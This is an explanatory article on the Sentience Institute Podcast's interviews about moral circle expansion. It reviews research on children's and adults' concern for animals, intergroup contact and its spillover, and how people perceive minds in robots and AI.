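# The Sentience Institute Podcast's interviews on moral circle expansion and its psychology

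## The podcast and its question

The Sentience Institute Podcast is a series of 23 interviews, released from December 2019 to February 2024, about how people come to care morally about kinds of beings they used to disregard. Its publisher, the Sentience Institute, is a small American nonprofit that Jacy Anthis, a computational social scientist, co-founded in 2017. The guests include psychologists, philosophers, campaigners, investors and people who run food companies. Some talk about pigs and elephants and others about robots and chatbots, but most of the conversations are about what leads a person or a whole society to extend moral concern to new beings, and whether anyone can bring that change about on purpose.

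### How the series began and ended

Sentience Institute announced the podcast in December 2019 and released three episodes at once, each an interview with the leader of an animal advocacy group: Ria Rehberg of Veganuary, Pei Su of ACTAsia and Kevin Schneider of the Nonhuman Rights Project. Interviews with social scientists and business leaders were to follow. Jamie Harris, a researcher at the institute, hosted the series. At the start of the first interview, Sentience Institute's *Kevin Schneider of the Nonhuman Rights Project on using litigation* (2019), Harris said the conversations would go as deep as they could, on the assumption that listeners already knew the basics of animal rights and of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Harris planned to keep the institute's work and personal opinions in the background, and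 added that nobody involved was a podcast expert, so they would learn as they went.

They kept to the first of these. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Sentience Institute Podcast*, which gives dates and running times for the whole series, lists the Schneider interview at two hours and twelve minutes and the shortest episode at almost an hour. Harris hosted the first 17 episodes. After a gap of just over a year, Michael Dello-Iacovo, the institute's strategy lead, took over with the eighteenth in August 2022. He stayed in the background less than Harris had, bringing the institute's own survey results into the conversation and comparing moral views with a guest.

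The podcast seems to have stopped. Its latest episode, with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, came out in February 2024, and there was nothing newer on Sentience Institute's podcast feed in May 2026 or on My Podcast Data in June.

The institute is still active. Its *Expanding humanity's moral circle* now describes it as an interdisciplinary think tank that studies "particularly digital minds and moral circle expansion". Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) describes new waves of two long-running surveys, one on artificial intelligence and one on animals and food, and studies of how people in Japan respond to robots, but does not mention the podcast. Sentience Institute has also described its team as "almost exclusively focused on digital minds research, rather than outreach", which may partly explain why the interviews lapsed.

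### The moral circle and who is in it

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society treats as morally important. A person's circle includes dogs if they think kicking a dog is wrong because it harms the dog, not just because the dog belongs to a neighbour. Moral circle expansion is the extension of moral concern to kinds of beings that people previously left out. For example, a country that has always let owners beat their horses might make such beatings a crime for the horses' sake.

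In his *History of European Morals* (1869), the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky described benevolence as a circle that first takes in the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. The philosopher Peter Singer used the image in the title of *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argued that reasoning itself widens the circle, because people who must justify their conduct to others in impartial terms find it hard to say why the justification should stop at their own group. Neither book shows that the circle grows steadily or never shrinks. Schneider, who has spent years asking judges to widen it, told Harris, "I don't see this at all as a linear path".

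The institute also takes a position on where the boundary ought to run. It is named for sentience, the capacity to have experiences that are good or bad for the one who has them. A dog that steps on a thorn has such an experience, but as far as anyone knows, a thermostat that registers a cold room does not. The word's meaning is imprecise. Dello-Iacovo suggested to the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger that "consciousness" often means a stream of thought and "sentience" means feeling well or badly. Metzinger replied that consciousness has little to do with thought, and that suffering does not require the familiar inner monologue.

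Two further terms describe ways of excluding sentient beings. Speciesism, a word the British psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970, means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. A person who would be outraged to see a dog in a narrow crate but shrugs at a pig in the same crate simply because it is a pig is speciesist in this sense. Substratism means giving a being less moral weight because of what it is made of. An example would be dismissing the suffering of a mind in a computer because it ran on silicon rather than living cells, even if it suffered exactly as a human does. Both terms apply only when species or material is itself the reason for giving less weight. Giving a thermostat no weight because it feels nothing is neither speciesist nor substratist, and much of the disagreement about animals and machines is really about what they feel.

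The psychologists on the podcast mostly study where people draw the boundary of the moral circle, not where it belongs. In Sentience Institute's *Matti Wilks on human-animal interaction and moral circle expansion* (2023), the psychologist Matti Wilks says, "My job is to understand what other people think." An experiment can find that adults rank a pig far below a person without settling whether they are right to.

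### From farmed animals to digital minds

In 2019 Harris told listeners that the series would concentrate on widening the moral circle to farmed animals. In August 2022, introducing Sentience Institute's *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), Dello-Iacovo said that the organisation had shifted its focus over several years towards artificial sentience, meaning machines that might feel. When introducing the final episode, Sentience Institute's *Eric Schwitzgebel on user perception of the moral status of AI* (2024), Dello-Iacovo no longer mentioned farmed animals. The subject was now moral circle expansion and "digital minds", defined as AIs that "seem to have" faculties such as autonomy, agency and sentience. Under that definition, a chatbot that feels nothing can be a digital mind if it seems to have these faculties.

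The podcast's turn to artificial beings was less sudden than it looks from the introductions. *Suggested questions for Kristof Dhont podcast*, an undated sheet for discussion groups written to accompany a January 2020 interview, already includes a question about whether advocates should focus on neglected human groups, on animals, or on possible future beings "such as sentient artificial or digital beings". Harris also discussed artificial beings with a guest in 2021.

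Dello-Iacovo explained the change most fully to Wilks, expecting that some listeners would be puzzled to hear about robot rights on what had been an animal podcast. Dello-Iacovo argued that beings matter morally because they have experiences that go well or badly for them. Digital minds may have such experiences in the future, or "maybe even now to an extent", and if they do, neither their species nor their material is a reason to ignore them. Wilks agreed that suffering matters regardless of who suffers.

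This argument against substratism is hard to fault if sentience is what counts. But it does not by itself justify moving an organisation's effort from animals to machines, because it does not show that any machine is sentient or soon will be, while few people who study pigs doubt that pigs can suffer. Metzinger, the first guest after the change of direction, told Dello-Iacovo that there is "an ocean of animal suffering on this planet" and that it has priority because it is happening now.

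Metzinger had a different reason for working on machines anyway, which was uncertainty about how soon they could become conscious. Metzinger suspected that conscious machines were not close, but there is no accepted theory of consciousness against which to test that hunch, and scientists have been wrong before about how far off a breakthrough was, as Metzinger noted of nuclear fission. On this view, the time to think about machine suffering is before anybody can say whether it exists. This argument supplies part of what the argument from sentience lacks, but it does not settle how much attention machines should get when animals already need it.

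### The guests

Seven of the guests gave the interviews that bear most directly on how moral concern grows and whether it spreads, and three of them are psychologists. Harris interviewed Kristof Dhont of the University of Kent on 7 January 2020. Dhont studies prejudice between human groups and its links with attitudes to animals. Kurt Gray, then at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, appeared on 30 October 2022 to discuss how people decide whether another being, including a robot, has a mind. Wilks, a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, appeared on 19 January 2023. Much of Wilks's work compares children's moral concern with that of adults.

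Schneider (3 December 2019) is a lawyer and was executive director of the Nonhuman Rights Project, which asks American courts to treat particular chimpanzees and elephants as legal persons. Laila Kassam (12 May 2020), who had worked in international development, co-founded Animal Think Tank and spoke about mass protest. Frank Baumgartner (22 July 2020), a political scientist at Chapel Hill, studies why governments leave a policy alone for decades and then suddenly overturn it. Tobias Baumann (23 June 2021) is a researcher and co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, which looks for ways to prevent severe suffering in the long-term future. Baumann discussed whether widening the moral circle is one such way, and returned for a second episode the next month.

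### What an interview can show

Researchers in interviews often speak from memory. Wilks gave a central result of one study as "I think it was two dogs or six pigs", and said that another finding, about people who work with cars, had possibly failed to replicate. Wilks also made some mistakes without signalling any doubt. To explain how early children understand that other people can hold false beliefs, Wilks described a test in which a child finds pencils in a box that should contain jelly beans, and called it the Sally-Anne task. That is the name of a different test, in which one doll moves another doll's marble. Both tests measure much the same ability at much the same age, so the mistake doesn't undermine the argument, but a reader who searched for the study by that name would find the wrong one. Wilks also said that two American agencies had just approved cultured meat, but only the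 Food and Drug Administration had cleared a product by then. The Department of Agriculture's approval came in June 2023.

Other claims had no paper behind them yet. Wilks mentioned unpublished work on children who become vegetarian in meat-eating families and on people who pledge a share of their income to charity, and said that an article on why children and adults differ was still being written. The hosts also asked for guesses. Dello-Iacovo told Wilks to "feel free to speculate wildly" about whether animals and digital minds might have higher pleasures. Wilks answered with caveats, which are easily lost when someone quotes the answer alone.

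Sympathy between host and guest is harder to correct for than a faulty memory. In Sentience Institute's *Kristof Dhont of University of Kent on intergroup contact research and research careers* (2020), Harris said that the goals of a conference Dhont was organising seemed closely aligned with those of nonprofits like the institute. Dhont has continued to work in that direction, and the University of Kent's *Dr Kristof Dhont* lists him as lead editor of a book called *Animal and Vegan Advocacy* (2026). Schneider and Kassam were professional campaigners. Baumgartner, whose books are about lobbying and the death penalty, is the clearest outsider among the seven. Judging by the 23 episode descriptions, no guest came on to argue that the moral circle should stay where it is. This doesn't make the guests' results wrong, but a sceptic would have asked questions that a sympathetic host might never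 think of.

The institute labels its transcripts "Automated, imperfect". Most of the errors are comic, such as the software's rendering of the host's surname as "Ho Yvo" in the feed's version of the last episode, but a few matter. The transcript of the Dhont interview attributes one of Dhont's answers to Harris. The Schneider transcript turns the careers organisation 80,000 Hours into "8,000 hours", and where Schneider evidently spoke of the fundamental rights that matter for elephants and chimpanzees, it has "the fundamental rights didn't matter". Not all the mistakes come from the software. The page for the final episode places Schwitzgebel at Berkeley, but Schwitzgebel teaches at the University of California, Riverside. For any number, name or exact wording, the study or the recording is more reliable.

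The interviews add the researchers' own views of how well supported the findings are, whereas journal articles tend to present each result with about the same confidence. Dhont said that the effect of friendly contact on prejudice holds however one measures it, and warned in the same conversation against overselling "a single study". Wilks called the work on children and animals "super early research".

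Follow-up questions can also lead guests to qualify their claims. Wilks's leading explanation for the gap between children and adults was that people learn speciesism from those around them. Dello-Iacovo asked why speciesism would then appear so late, since children watch their parents from birth. Wilks conceded that social learning was probably not the full explanation, and suggested that older children also begin to notice the sacrifices that helping everyone would require. When asked about changing people's values later in life, Wilks pointed to a gap in the research, having never seen a study that follows how the moral circle changes with age.

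## Experiments and surveys on who receives moral concern

Much of what psychologists know about age and moral concern comes from asking children and adults the same questions. In Wilks's best-known experiment, both groups chose which of two sinking boats to save.

### Two sinking boats

Wilks recalled to Sentience Institute that adults would save one person over a hundred dogs or pigs, while children between five and ten would sacrifice the person to save two dogs or six pigs. The published results, which Wilks reported with Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), are less clear-cut.

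Participants learned that two boats were sinking, that nobody aboard could swim and that they could save only one boat. They could also answer "can't decide". In some rounds the choice was between one person and one, two, ten or a hundred dogs, and in others it was between one dog and up to a hundred people. The researchers repeated these choices with pigs in place of dogs. They added questions such as one person or ten plates to identify children who were just picking the larger number. After exclusions, the main study had 207 children aged five to nine and 222 adults, all in the United States.

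When the choice was between one person and one dog, 35% of the children saved the person, 28% saved the dog and the rest could not decide. Among adults, 85% saved the person and 8% the dog. With a hundred dogs in the other boat, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults still saved the person. That 61% is well short of the "almost all adults" in the paper's abstract, and the rest either saved the dogs or could not decide. When the choice was between one person and one pig, 57% of the children and 93% of the adults saved the person, more than with one dog, though most children chose the pigs once there were ten. No child faced six pigs, so Wilks's figure of six may be an estimate of the number, below ten, at which most children switched.

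Wilks and Caviola also turned each participant's choices into a score for each animal. Each dilemma was worth log₂(2x) points, where x was the larger number of beings, so saving one person over a hundred dogs added 7.64 points and over ten dogs added 4.32. The scores ran from −14.96 (animals always first) to 14.96 (people always first), and zero meant equal worth. Children averaged 0.24 for dogs, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 4.58 for pigs. Adults averaged 9.89 for dogs and 12.3 for pigs. The children's scores varied widely, and their near-zero average for dogs includes some who firmly preferred people and others who firmly preferred dogs.

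The children rated the intelligence of people, dogs and pigs, and their capacity to feel pain, sadness and fear, much as the adults did, so they were not simply overestimating the animals. They do not seem to have been picking favourites either, because the gap between children and adults was nearly as wide in a smaller second study, in which 61 children and 64 adults chose on behalf of a "Mr. X" who always does the right thing.

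Dogs are a favourable test, though. Neldner and Wilks report in *How Do Children Value Animals?* that children love pets and beautiful animals but fear snakes and spiders, and none of these dilemmas required weighing a person against spiders. Familiarity seems to matter too. In the main study, children who regularly spent time with dogs scored −2.26, slightly in the dogs' favour, while the others scored 2.40.

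The boat scenarios also measure only whose death people would prevent. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, a study of how people judge torture and killing, the victim's species independently affected judgements about killing, whereas judgements about suffering depended mostly on how much people thought the victim could suffer. Someone who would save one person over a hundred pigs may still object strongly to hurting a pig.

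### The dilemmas in Poland and Spain

In *Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do*, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) recreated the dilemma in Poland with Lego. A runaway train was approaching a fork, with people on one track and dogs or chimpanzees on the other, and 170 children aged six to nine pointed to the track it should take. Online, 178 adults answered from photographs of the figures. The researchers suspected that Poles would put humans further ahead of animals than Americans do, partly because of Catholic teaching. All the children took religion classes at school.

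| One against one | Children who saved the person | Adults who saved the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person or dog, United States (Wilks and Caviola) | 35% | 85% |
| Person or pig, United States (Wilks and Caviola) | 57% | 93% |
| Person or dog, Poland (Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues) | 58% | 83% |
| Person or chimpanzee, Poland (Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues) | 72% | 89% |

In the dog dilemma, the Polish children look more partial to humans than the American children almost entirely because fewer of them declined to choose. Only one Polish child answered "can't decide", compared with more than a third of the Americans. Among the American children who did choose, 56% saved the person, almost the same share as in Poland. The difference between children and adults appeared again with a new country, a new animal and a new task, which makes it one of the better-supported claims on the podcast.

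Scenarios involving boats or trains can't separate the effect of species from that of intelligence, because people are more intelligent than dogs as well as being human. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Becoming Speciesist* with a story about magical snow that long ago made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. The clever person and the clever monkey were equally intelligent, and everyone in the story could feel pain and emotion equally. The researchers tested 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, then 94 children and 91 adults in Spain.

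The researchers scored each choice from −1 (save the person) to 1 (save the monkey). When the choice was between a clever person and an equally clever monkey, adults averaged −0.62 in the United States and −0.60 in Spain, while children averaged −0.14 and −0.18. Because intelligence and feeling were held equal, this preference for the person looks like speciesism in the strict sense, and it was much stronger in adults. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, children in both countries leaned towards saving the monkey, while adults leaned slightly towards saving the person.

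The Spanish participants also chose between one person and five monkeys, and here the difference between children and adults was no longer significant. The adults' averages ranged from −0.15 to 0.24, so they were roughly split over whether five monkeys outweigh one human. Caviola and colleagues find this result hard to interpret, but it fits poorly with the idea that adults will save one person over almost any number of animals.

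### Why the preference comes late

Wilks bases the case for social learning on when children's biases appear. Children sorted into groups on a trivial basis strongly favour their own group by about age four. Their preference for humans over animals is still weak at nine or ten, and Wilks and Caviola found no significant change between five and nine. Wilks reasons that an inborn bias would probably have appeared by then, so children more likely learn the preference from other people. They find out where meat comes from and see that it doesn't trouble the adults around them.

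The late appearance of a trait is, on its own, weak evidence that it is learned, since puberty also comes late and isn't learned. Dello-Iacovo's question about parents raises the opposite problem, that a trait which appears early could still be learned because learning could start at birth. Wilks replied mostly by discussing the simple rules adults teach small children, such as sharing equally and being kind to everybody. Six-year-olds can apply the sharing rule so strictly that they throw away a spare item rather than let one group have more, and only later do they learn to share according to need. Concern for others might change in the same way, as a child who began by caring about everyone learns that helping requires sacrifice and that helping one being can mean not helping another.

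*When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the article Wilks was writing at the time of the interview. It keeps both explanations and adds a third, that children are still developing their understanding of ideas such as kinship and distance. A young child may know that a friend differs from a stranger without seeing that friendship brings special duties. The article also gives social learning a larger role than it had in the interview. Young children may be generous partly because parents and teachers tell them to help everyone, in which case their wide moral circle is as much a product of teaching as the narrower one they develop later.

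The best evidence that culture matters comes from an earlier study by Marshall, which the article describes. Children aged five to ten in five countries heard about a child who had fallen or was hungry while a parent, a friend or a stranger was nearby. In every country, the youngest children thought all three had to help. In Germany and the United States, older children thought only parents did. Older children in India and Japan generally still thought friends and strangers had a duty too, and in Uganda older children were even more likely than younger ones to think so. If children narrowed their circles simply because they came to understand what people give up by helping, the narrowing should appear in all five countries, but it doesn't. However, these stories were about people helping people, and the studies using animal dilemmas were done in Western countries, so speciesism still hasn't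 been tested across cultures in the same way.

The reasons American children give support the same conclusion. In *Does Distance Matter?* (Marshall and Wilks, 2024), 406 children and adults judged whether strangers had to help one another. Younger children talked about how bad the situation was ("She might have broken her leg"), while older ones tended to say that "everyone gets to choose what they want to do", which sounds like something they heard from adults.

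In these studies, children say people have a narrower range of duties as they get older, but their own behaviour may not change in the same way. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that older children give more stickers to strangers than younger ones do, and are more willing to give up something of their own to correct an unfair division. They consider the research on behaviour too mixed to support a firm conclusion.

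In *The Development of Speciesism*, McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022) gave a speciesism questionnaire to 479 people in England. On a scale from 1 to 7, children of about nine to eleven averaged 2.03, students aged 18 to 21 averaged 2.56 and older adults averaged 2.42. Asked to sort a farm animal as "food" or "pet", about half of the children chose "pet", compared with a fifth of the older adults. The researchers had also planned to test adolescents, but the coronavirus lockdown prevented it, so the study can't show how speciesism changes during the teenage years.

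McGuire and Faber filled that gap in *How Should We Treat Farmed Animals?* (2025), which compared 89 adolescents with 113 adults. The adolescents were more speciesist than the adults and thought that farmed animals deserved worse treatment. Speciesism seems to rise in adolescence and then partly fall, rather than climb steadily as it would if children gradually absorbed an adult norm. According to the summary in Faunalytics' *Adolescents Are More Speciesist Than Adults*, the researchers suspect that teenagers learn how meat is produced while they still care about animals, and settle the conflict by caring less. That would explain the peak, but neither study followed the same people as they grew up, so differences between generations could produce part of the pattern.

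### Measuring the whole circle

Researchers can use a sinking-boat dilemma to compare only two kinds of being at a time. To measure the moral circle as a whole, psychologists use the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Wilks's colleague Charlie Crimston developed as a doctoral student. Respondents place each of 30 entities, ranging from relatives to animals, plants and murderers, in the inner circle of moral concern (3 points), the outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside (0), for a total between 0 and 90. *The developmental origins of moral concern* (Neldner et al., 2018) describes the usual adult arrangement, with family and friends at the centre, human outgroups further out, animals and the environment at the edge, and villains beyond it.

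Two people can have the same total score but care about different groups. One might rate chimpanzees and forests highly and foreigners low, another might do the reverse, and both could score 45. Josh Rottman, Crimston and a colleague found in *Tree-huggers versus human-lovers* (2021) that some people valued nature above human outgroups. Wilks said that researchers had tended to assume that anyone who cared a lot about human outgroups would also care a lot about animals.

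A low rating is also ambiguous. Wilks gave the example of a chair and a white supremacist, which both end up at the edge of most people's moral circles, the chair because nothing can go well or badly for it and the white supremacist because of what they have done. Someone might rate white supremacists higher after forgiving wrongdoers or recognising that even wrongdoers can suffer. Neither change is much like discovering that an insect can feel, but the scale records all three as the same expansion.

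Most research on the moral circle has looked at which traits of a being earn it concern, such as beauty or apparent intelligence. Bastian Jaeger and Wilks estimated how much of the variation in people's ratings comes from differences between the beings judged. As Wilks summarised it, those differences account for only about 30%. Another 30% or so comes from the person judging, since some people give more concern to everything on the list. A similar share comes from the combination of the two, as when a beekeeper cares unusually strongly about bees. The exact shares must depend on the list, since the being judged would matter more in a list that ran from mothers to murderers than in a list of farm animals. Still, persuading everyone that chickens are clever would leave much of the disagreement about chickens in place.

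### What raises concern and what lowers it

Wilks thought that people's values become hard to change after a certain age and knew of only one study that had shifted people's moral circles through more than a change in wording. In that study, James Kirby, who supervised Wilks's doctorate, gave people a form of compassion training and measured their moral concern on Crimston's scale. About two weeks later, they extended moral concern to a wider range of beings, and Wilks particularly remembered an increase in concern for villains. Wilks gave no figure for the size of the change, and two weeks is a short follow-up. Greater concern for villains also does not show whether the training would increase concern for animals such as pigs.

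Wilks was wary of working with children instead, even though they start out more sympathetic to animals. Some parents were shocked to see their child save two dogs over a person, even in a hypothetical game, and teaching children not to eat meat would conflict with their families' habits.

Wilks told Dello-Iacovo that people are more likely to deny that an animal has a mind if they think of it as food. McGuire and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw the same animal differently once they thought of it as food, and others in which people disregarded facts about a food animal's intelligence. Marshall and colleagues describe a comparison of chickens with kakapos, parrots that few people think of eating. Children were less inclined than adults to ignore evidence of intelligence in the animals that people eat. *Children's developing moral concern for animals* (2023), a doctoral thesis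 from Lancaster University, likewise concludes that children lack the self-serving judgements typical of adults, although one part of the adult pattern did not replicate in a follow-up with 223 people.

If eating animals leads people to play down the animals' minds, evidence of those minds will have the least effect on the people whose habits it is meant to change. It may be easier to change what they eat first.

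### Whether a wider circle weakens its centre

Dello-Iacovo raised the concern that widening the moral circle might dilute it, so that people who care more about distant beings care less about those close to them. Many people would object to that. Marshall and colleagues report that American adults tend to blame someone who helps a stranger instead of a relative, and that some critics of moral expansion want an ordered love in which people put those nearest to them first.

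Dello-Iacovo suggested using the Moral Expansiveness Scale to find out, and Wilks agreed that it could help. The scale would identify people who moved their own families outwards, but it would miss subtler dilution because respondents can put everyone in the inner circle without moving anyone else out. Wilks and Caviola chose sinking-boat dilemmas partly because separate ratings let people assign high worth to everything. A parent's time and money are limited, so a proper test would have to look at how people spend them.

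Wilks did not find the objection compelling. Wilks concludes from the work on speciesism that people should care somewhat more about the animals they now treat worst, which demands much less than caring about animals and humans equally and takes less away from anybody else. Wilks would accept some dilution, so long as nobody neglected their own child to save children on the other side of the world. Wilks granted that a few people come close to that, and mentioned *Strangers Drowning*, a book about extreme altruists, some of whom grow less compassionate towards those nearest to them. But such people are rare, and Wilks doubted that many people would ever rate their friends and family low.

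## Whether concern for one group spreads to others, including machines

A small shift of concern towards farmed animals would achieve more if it spread to other beings, an effect researchers call spillover. Most of the evidence for spillover comes from research on prejudice between human groups, especially research on intergroup contact, which is direct interaction between members of different groups.

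### A week in Morocco

In 1954 the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact reduces prejudice when two groups meet as equals, cooperate, share goals and have the support of people in authority. In Sentience Institute's *Kristof Dhont of University of Kent on intergroup contact research* (2020), Dhont told Harris that positive contact consistently reduces prejudice. He said the effect tends to be strongest in people high in social dominance orientation, a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others, which would mean that contact works best on the people who start out most prejudiced.

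Harris asked about one study, which *Changing the ideological roots of prejudice* (Dhont, Van Hiel and Hewstone, 2014) describes in full. Seventy-one pupils from three Flemish high schools, aged about 17 and mostly girls, spent a week in Morocco. They went hiking with Moroccan pupils, visited their families and worked with them on school assignments such as interviewing a local resident. The Flemish pupils filled in a questionnaire a week before the trip and another within two weeks of coming home. On five-point scales, their average social dominance orientation fell from 2.39 to 2.21 and their prejudice against Moroccans from 2.94 to 2.81.

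Harris thought this was a disappointing return on the expense of a school trip. Dhont agreed that the difference was very small but said psychologists had long regarded social dominance orientation as a fixed part of personality, so any fall was notable. These pupils also scored low to begin with and had little room to drop. Pupils with more hierarchical views might change more, though nobody had tested that. The schools had organised the trips, and the researchers paid only for collecting the data. That made the study cheap but doesn't answer Harris's objection, because somebody still had to pay for the trips.

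A bigger weakness is that the study had no control group. The researchers acknowledge that pupils may have discussed the questions while they were away and given more acceptable answers the second time. As a partial check, they asked the pupils about their dealings with Moroccans. Attitudes changed more among those who described the contact as more enjoyable and less superficial, while the amount of contact made no difference. But the pupils rated the contact in the same questionnaire that recorded their final attitudes, and those who came home liking Moroccans would probably remember the meetings more fondly.

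An earlier study of the exchange programme, *Opening Closed Minds* (Dhont, Roets and Van Hiel, 2011), compared 26 pupils who went to Morocco with 34 from other classes at the same two schools who stayed in Belgium. On a seven-point scale of negative feeling towards Moroccans, the travellers averaged 3.50 and the others 4.63. That is a much larger gap, but the researchers questioned the pupils only after the trip, so the classes may already have differed. The gap appeared mainly among pupils who disliked ambiguity and wanted firm answers, which fits Dhont's view that contact reduces prejudice most in people prone to it.

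Dhont and colleagues also surveyed 363 Belgian adults twice, about three months apart. People who had more frequent pleasant contact with Turkish or Moroccan immigrants at the start scored lower on social dominance orientation later, after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. Contact also predicted slightly less prejudice (a standardised effect of −0.07), but prejudice predicted less contact about twice as strongly (−0.15). Some of the association between contact and tolerance therefore exists because prejudiced people avoid contact with immigrants.

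### What the randomised studies found

Dhont's confidence came from a large body of research. In *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006), Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies and concluded that contact typically reduces prejudice, and that neither publication bias nor the selection of participants explained the result. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.21. Earlier in the interview, Dhont described a correlation of about 0.20 as real but "really, really small" for practical purposes.

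Only a small fraction of those 515 studies assigned people to contact at random, which is the surest way to deal with prejudiced people avoiding contact. Since then, reviewers have concentrated on randomised experiments, and the estimates have shrunk. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, summarises the earlier reviews and adds a new one limited to experiments whose researchers had publicly registered their main outcomes in advance, so they could not choose the most favourable results afterwards. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

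| Review | Studies | Average effect | Effect in studies with plans registered in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006 | 515 | 0.43 | not separated |
| Paluck and colleagues, 2019 | 27 | 0.39 | 0.016 (3 studies) |
| Clochard, 2024 | 44 | 0.22 | about 0.13 (13 studies) |
| Lowe, 2025 | 41 | 0.08 for contact itself; 0.13 for programmes that combine contact with something else, such as training | the same (all 41 registered) |

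An effect of 0.08 is roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. Contact still seems to help, but much less than the older research suggested. The first of the warnings was already in print when Dhont spoke to Harris.

Most of these experiments were also far less intensive than a week abroad. The median contact was one hour, and half of the programmes introduced each participant to only one member of the other group. Longer contact might do more, but Lowe found no larger effects in face-to-face programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, likewise concludes that contact can reduce prejudice but that the evidence shows little about which kinds work best. In that review, programmes with common goals, which Allport recommended, tended to have smaller effects.

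### From people met to groups never met

Harris was more interested in whether a fall in prejudice towards one group would extend to others. Dhont said it does to some extent, and called this the secondary transfer effect, in which contact with one group also improves a person's attitudes to other groups they have not met. A Belgian who makes Moroccan friends might become friendlier towards Turks as well. Dhont suggested that this happens because contact weakens people's attachment to social hierarchy in general, which would affect their view of every group near the bottom.

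Harris had not heard of the effect and was excited by it, because Sentience Institute's strategy partly assumes that concern for farmed animals will help wild animals and perhaps artificial beings later. Dhont was more careful, saying that the effect is about as large as the original one when the second group closely resembles the first, but shrinks as the groups become less alike. Reaching very different groups would take "a bit more than that". Pigs differ from Moroccans far more than Turks do, and computer programs differ even more.

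Concern for individuals may spread only weakly, even to the rest of their own group. According to Lowe, the 2006 review found that contact had effects of similar size on attitudes to the people met, to their group and to groups that weren't involved. In the pre-registered experiments, however, contact changed how participants treated and felt about the people they met more than it changed their view of the whole group. If a pupil's friendship with one Moroccan family does little to improve that pupil's opinion of Moroccans, it probably does little for their opinion of other groups.

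If people become less attached to hierarchy in general, their concern could still extend to distant groups without first extending to each group in between. The Morocco study offers some support for this, because the pupils' social dominance orientation fell. But the researchers asked only about Moroccans, so they couldn't tell whether the pupils had also warmed to other minorities or to animals.

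### Contact with animals

In January 2020, Dhont knew of one published paper that tried the same approach with animals. People who imagined contact with animals reported better attitudes towards them afterwards. Harris thought this was promising because imagining contact costs less than a trip to a farm sanctuary, but Dhont doubted that the change would last. The effects were not very strong, and participants might have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted or been in a good mood.

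Studies of real contact with animals were under way, but Dhont could not discuss any results. Dhont expected school visits to sanctuaries to help, because children who bonded with a farm animal as they do with a pet might stop categorizing the two separately. The barrier was empathy, which Dhont thought was much harder to feel for an animal than for a person from another group. A visit could also backfire if an animal lashed out and left a child with a lasting fear.

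In the sinking-boat study, children who regularly spent time with dogs showed more concern for them, which fits the idea that contact increases concern. But families who like dogs are also more likely to have one, and the result does not show whether those children cared more about pigs.

Meeting people who care about animals can have the opposite effect. Harris told Dhont about an experiment by the psychologist Hank Rothgerber in which people exposed to a vegetarian were less inclined to believe that animals have mental capacities than people exposed to someone on a gluten-free diet. Dhont found this plausible because meat-eaters want to see themselves as good people and may defend their habits when a vegetarian seems to challenge them, but he was not convinced that everyone reacts this way.

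### How people see minds in machines

Contact with a machine, unlike contact with Moroccans, raises the question of whether the other party has a mind. In Sentience Institute's *Kurt Gray on human-robot interaction and mind perception* (2022), Gray explained that people can't observe other minds directly, so they have to infer them, and they infer different amounts of mind from the same evidence. For example, Gray looks at his parents' two Akitas and sees two dogs looking at a wall, while his parents see animals that are nostalgic for the old days or worried about the government.

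People make these judgements along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to think, plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). Most people credit dogs with more experience than agency, and a corporation such as Google with more agency than experience. They credit an ordinary adult with plenty of both and a rock with neither. People usually see robots and AI systems much as they see Google. They readily accept that a machine can plan a route or assess an insurance claim, but they don't expect it to feel anything.

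That position makes it hard to attract sympathy, and competence may make it harder. Gray's research suggests that people sort others into those who do good or harm and those who receive it, and overlook the suffering of the doers. For example, they assume that both heroes and villains can keep a hand in ice water longer than other people can. If people think about machines the same way, they would see a very capable AI as something that acts on others and doesn't need protection.

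Giving machines apparent feelings might not solve the problem. Robots that look almost human make many people uneasy, a reaction known as the uncanny valley. Gray attributes it to the sense that the robot can feel when machines are not supposed to. Gray also described unpublished work in which people feared that robots with feelings would resent how they were treated and rise up. But Gray thought people would get used to such machines, and that in everyday life a convincing appearance of feeling would usually be enough. Lonely people already tend to see more mind in machines than others do.

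Dello-Iacovo asked whether imagining an AI's point of view could reduce prejudice against it, as it may with people and animals. Gray distinguished imagining what it is like to be an AI from feeling sorry for a robot boy in a film, where viewers are really sympathising with a child. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat, and bats are at least mammals, like us. Gray suspected that someone who tried to imagine being a circuit board would fail and conclude that it was too alien to worry about, so the exercise "could make us less sympathetic". Gray made this prediction in conversation and said the question had not come up before.

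### Robots as a common outsider

Robots may also affect moral concern by changing how people treat each other. In a study run by Gray's colleague Josh Jackson, participants imagined being the treasurer of a community after an apocalypse and divided money among its members, who did various jobs. The members were white, Black and Asian people, and in one version there were also robots. White participants gave Black members less than white members for the same job, but the gap was much smaller when the community included robots, though Gray could not remember whether it disappeared.

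Gray attributed this to robots making human differences look minor. Gray imagined the treasurer reasoning, "Let's screw the robots over and keep the money for the humans." This spillover is awkward for anyone who hopes to widen the moral circle to machines, because people became fairer to one another by agreeing that robots did not count. As a thought experiment, Gray suggested that being cruel to AI might help unite humanity.

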